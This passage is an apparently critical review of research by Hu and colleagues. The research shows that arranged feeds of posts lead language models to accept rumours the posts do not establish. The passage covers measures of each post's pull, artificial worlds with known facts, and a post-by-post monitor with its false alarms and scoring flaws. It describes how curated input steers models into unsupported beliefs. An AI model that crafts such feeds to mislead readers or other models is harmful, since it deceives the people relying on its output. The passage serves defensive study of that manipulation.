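Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 20% without reading any posts and 50% after reading one. The margins are −1.39 and 0, so the pull of the post is 1.39.

For each of the 223 arranged feeds, Hu and colleagues removed the post with the strongest pull and had the model judge the rest. They compared this with removing another post at random. Removing the strongest post lowered the margin by an average of 2.73 more (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 3.30), enough to reduce a probability of 90% to about 37%. The difference varied widely between models, from 0.08 for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 7.71 for Qwen2.5 14B.

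Removing the strongest post reversed an acceptance in 15.5% of the feeds, and removing a random one did so in 4.8%. These percentages include feeds the model had not accepted. Among the feeds it had accepted, the figures are about 30% and 10%, averaged over the six models. So the posts that persuade a model when it reads them alone also matter in the full feed, but removing any one post leaves most acceptances unchanged.

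The strongest posts did not persuade the models when placed among ordinary reports about the same event. Hu and colleagues inserted them into 349 such feeds, and the belief margin rose by only 0.08 on average, with a confidence interval that included zero. A report that Merabet was at the scene seems to suggest that he died first only when the other posts lead the reader to that conclusion.

### Worlds with known facts

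A post can strongly influence belief in a claim because it proves the claim or because it leads to an unsupported guess. With real news, it is hard to tell which, so Hu and colleagues built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact. Each world consists of entities joined by relations, such as one event happening before another or one place being inside another.

In such a world, a program can check whether the posts establish a claim. If one post reports that A happened before B, and another that B happened before C, together they establish that A happened before C. If the posts report only that A happened before both B and C, they don't establish the order of B and C, and a reader who concludes that B came first has added a connection that the posts don't support.

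Hu and colleagues tested whether the pattern of pulls could reveal a misleading feed. They calculated the standard deviation of the pulls in each feed, which is large when some posts have a much stronger effect than others. This measure had looked promising in the real news feeds, where an arranged feed had a larger spread than an ordinary one 72% of the time, averaged over the six models.

The measure failed in the artificial worlds. Three models judged both misleading feeds and feeds that the same procedure had written from sufficient evidence. The misleading feed had the larger spread only 28% of the time for Qwen3 8B, 41% for Qwen2.5 7B and 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. An alarm triggered by a spread that was unusually large compared with that of short, plain statements of fact would have flagged between 81% and 100% of the well-supported feeds.

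The spread seems to reflect how a feed is written rather than whether it misleads. It was larger in misleading feeds than in short plain statements at least 90% of the time for all eight models in that comparison. But it did not reliably distinguish misleading feeds from feeds in which the same procedure narrated randomly selected relevant facts. Posts in both kinds of feed were about 250 characters long, while the plain statements averaged 46.

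This is good evidence that a post's influence on a model does not show whether the post is valid evidence. A decisive report and a misleading hint can both raise a model's belief in a claim, so developers who monitor only the change in belief will confuse them.

The artificial worlds could also have provided the cleanest test of narrative overfitting, because nobody can dispute the labels and the models can't have memorised the events. The three models accepted at least 96% of the claims that the posts established, even when this required combining several posts. But Hu and colleagues do not report how often the models accepted claims that the posts left open. Without that figure, we cannot calculate discriminability (d') or tell whether the models reasoned well or simply tended to accept every claim.

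### A monitor that looks for direct support

Since influence is a poor guide, Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks what each post contributes. GPT-4.1 mini compares every post with the claim and decides whether it would establish the claim if accurate, merely suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant. The monitor then calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim:

promotion = (establishing posts + suggestive posts − opposing posts) / half the number of posts

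The formula rounds half the number of posts up to a whole number and limits promotion to between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm if promotion is at least 0.5 and no single post establishes the claim. For example, five posts in a feed of seven might suggest that an airport has closed, by reporting delays or stranded passengers. Of the other two, one counts against the closure and one is irrelevant. Promotion is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1, so the alarm goes off. If one of the five were an official notice of the closure, the alarm would not go off.

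When there was an alarm, the reader model received a warning that the posts were consistent with the claim but did not establish it. The model could also now answer "uncertain". Hu and colleagues tested four models on the 158 rumours and on 80 true claims, with feeds from the same procedure. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with the original feeds, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points with feeds that the procedure had written again from scratch with fictional names.

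These gains are less impressive than they look, because a model that never accepted anything would be right about all 158 rumours and score 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the rewritten feeds, and each scored lower on the original ones. Some of the improvement probably comes from the "uncertain" option and the warning's instruction to use it. A control condition with that option but no warning would separate the two effects.

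In one comparison, the monitor raised an alarm for 144 of the 158 arranged feeds and for only 7 of 158 feeds of randomly chosen posts in chronological order, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. But the chronological feeds were easy to tell apart from the arranged ones because they hardly promoted the rumours, with an average promotion of 0.09.

The 80 true claims are a harder test because their feeds promoted them as strongly as the other feeds promoted the rumours. The monitor found an establishing post in only 31 of these feeds. Hu and colleagues do not give the number of alarms for the other 49, but average promotion was 0.889, so at most 17 of the 80 feeds can have been below the 0.5 threshold. The monitor must therefore have raised an alarm for between 32 and 49 of the true claims (40% to 61%).

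This is partly because the monitor considers only one post at a time. Hu and colleagues give the example of a claim that a plane descended rapidly. Two altitude readings a minute apart could establish this together, but the monitor would treat each as merely suggestive because neither is enough alone. It would also raise an alarm about the claim that A happened before C if one post reported that A happened before B and another reported that B happened before C.

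A deeper problem is that the accuracy score depends on whether a claim is true, while narrative overfitting means accepting a claim that the posts do not establish, whether or not it is true. If a feed only hints at a true claim, the score counts acceptance as correct and caution as an error, so a model could lose marks for following the warning. The artificial worlds would allow a fairer test, because a program can check whether the posts establish each claim, including claims that can only be established by combining several posts.
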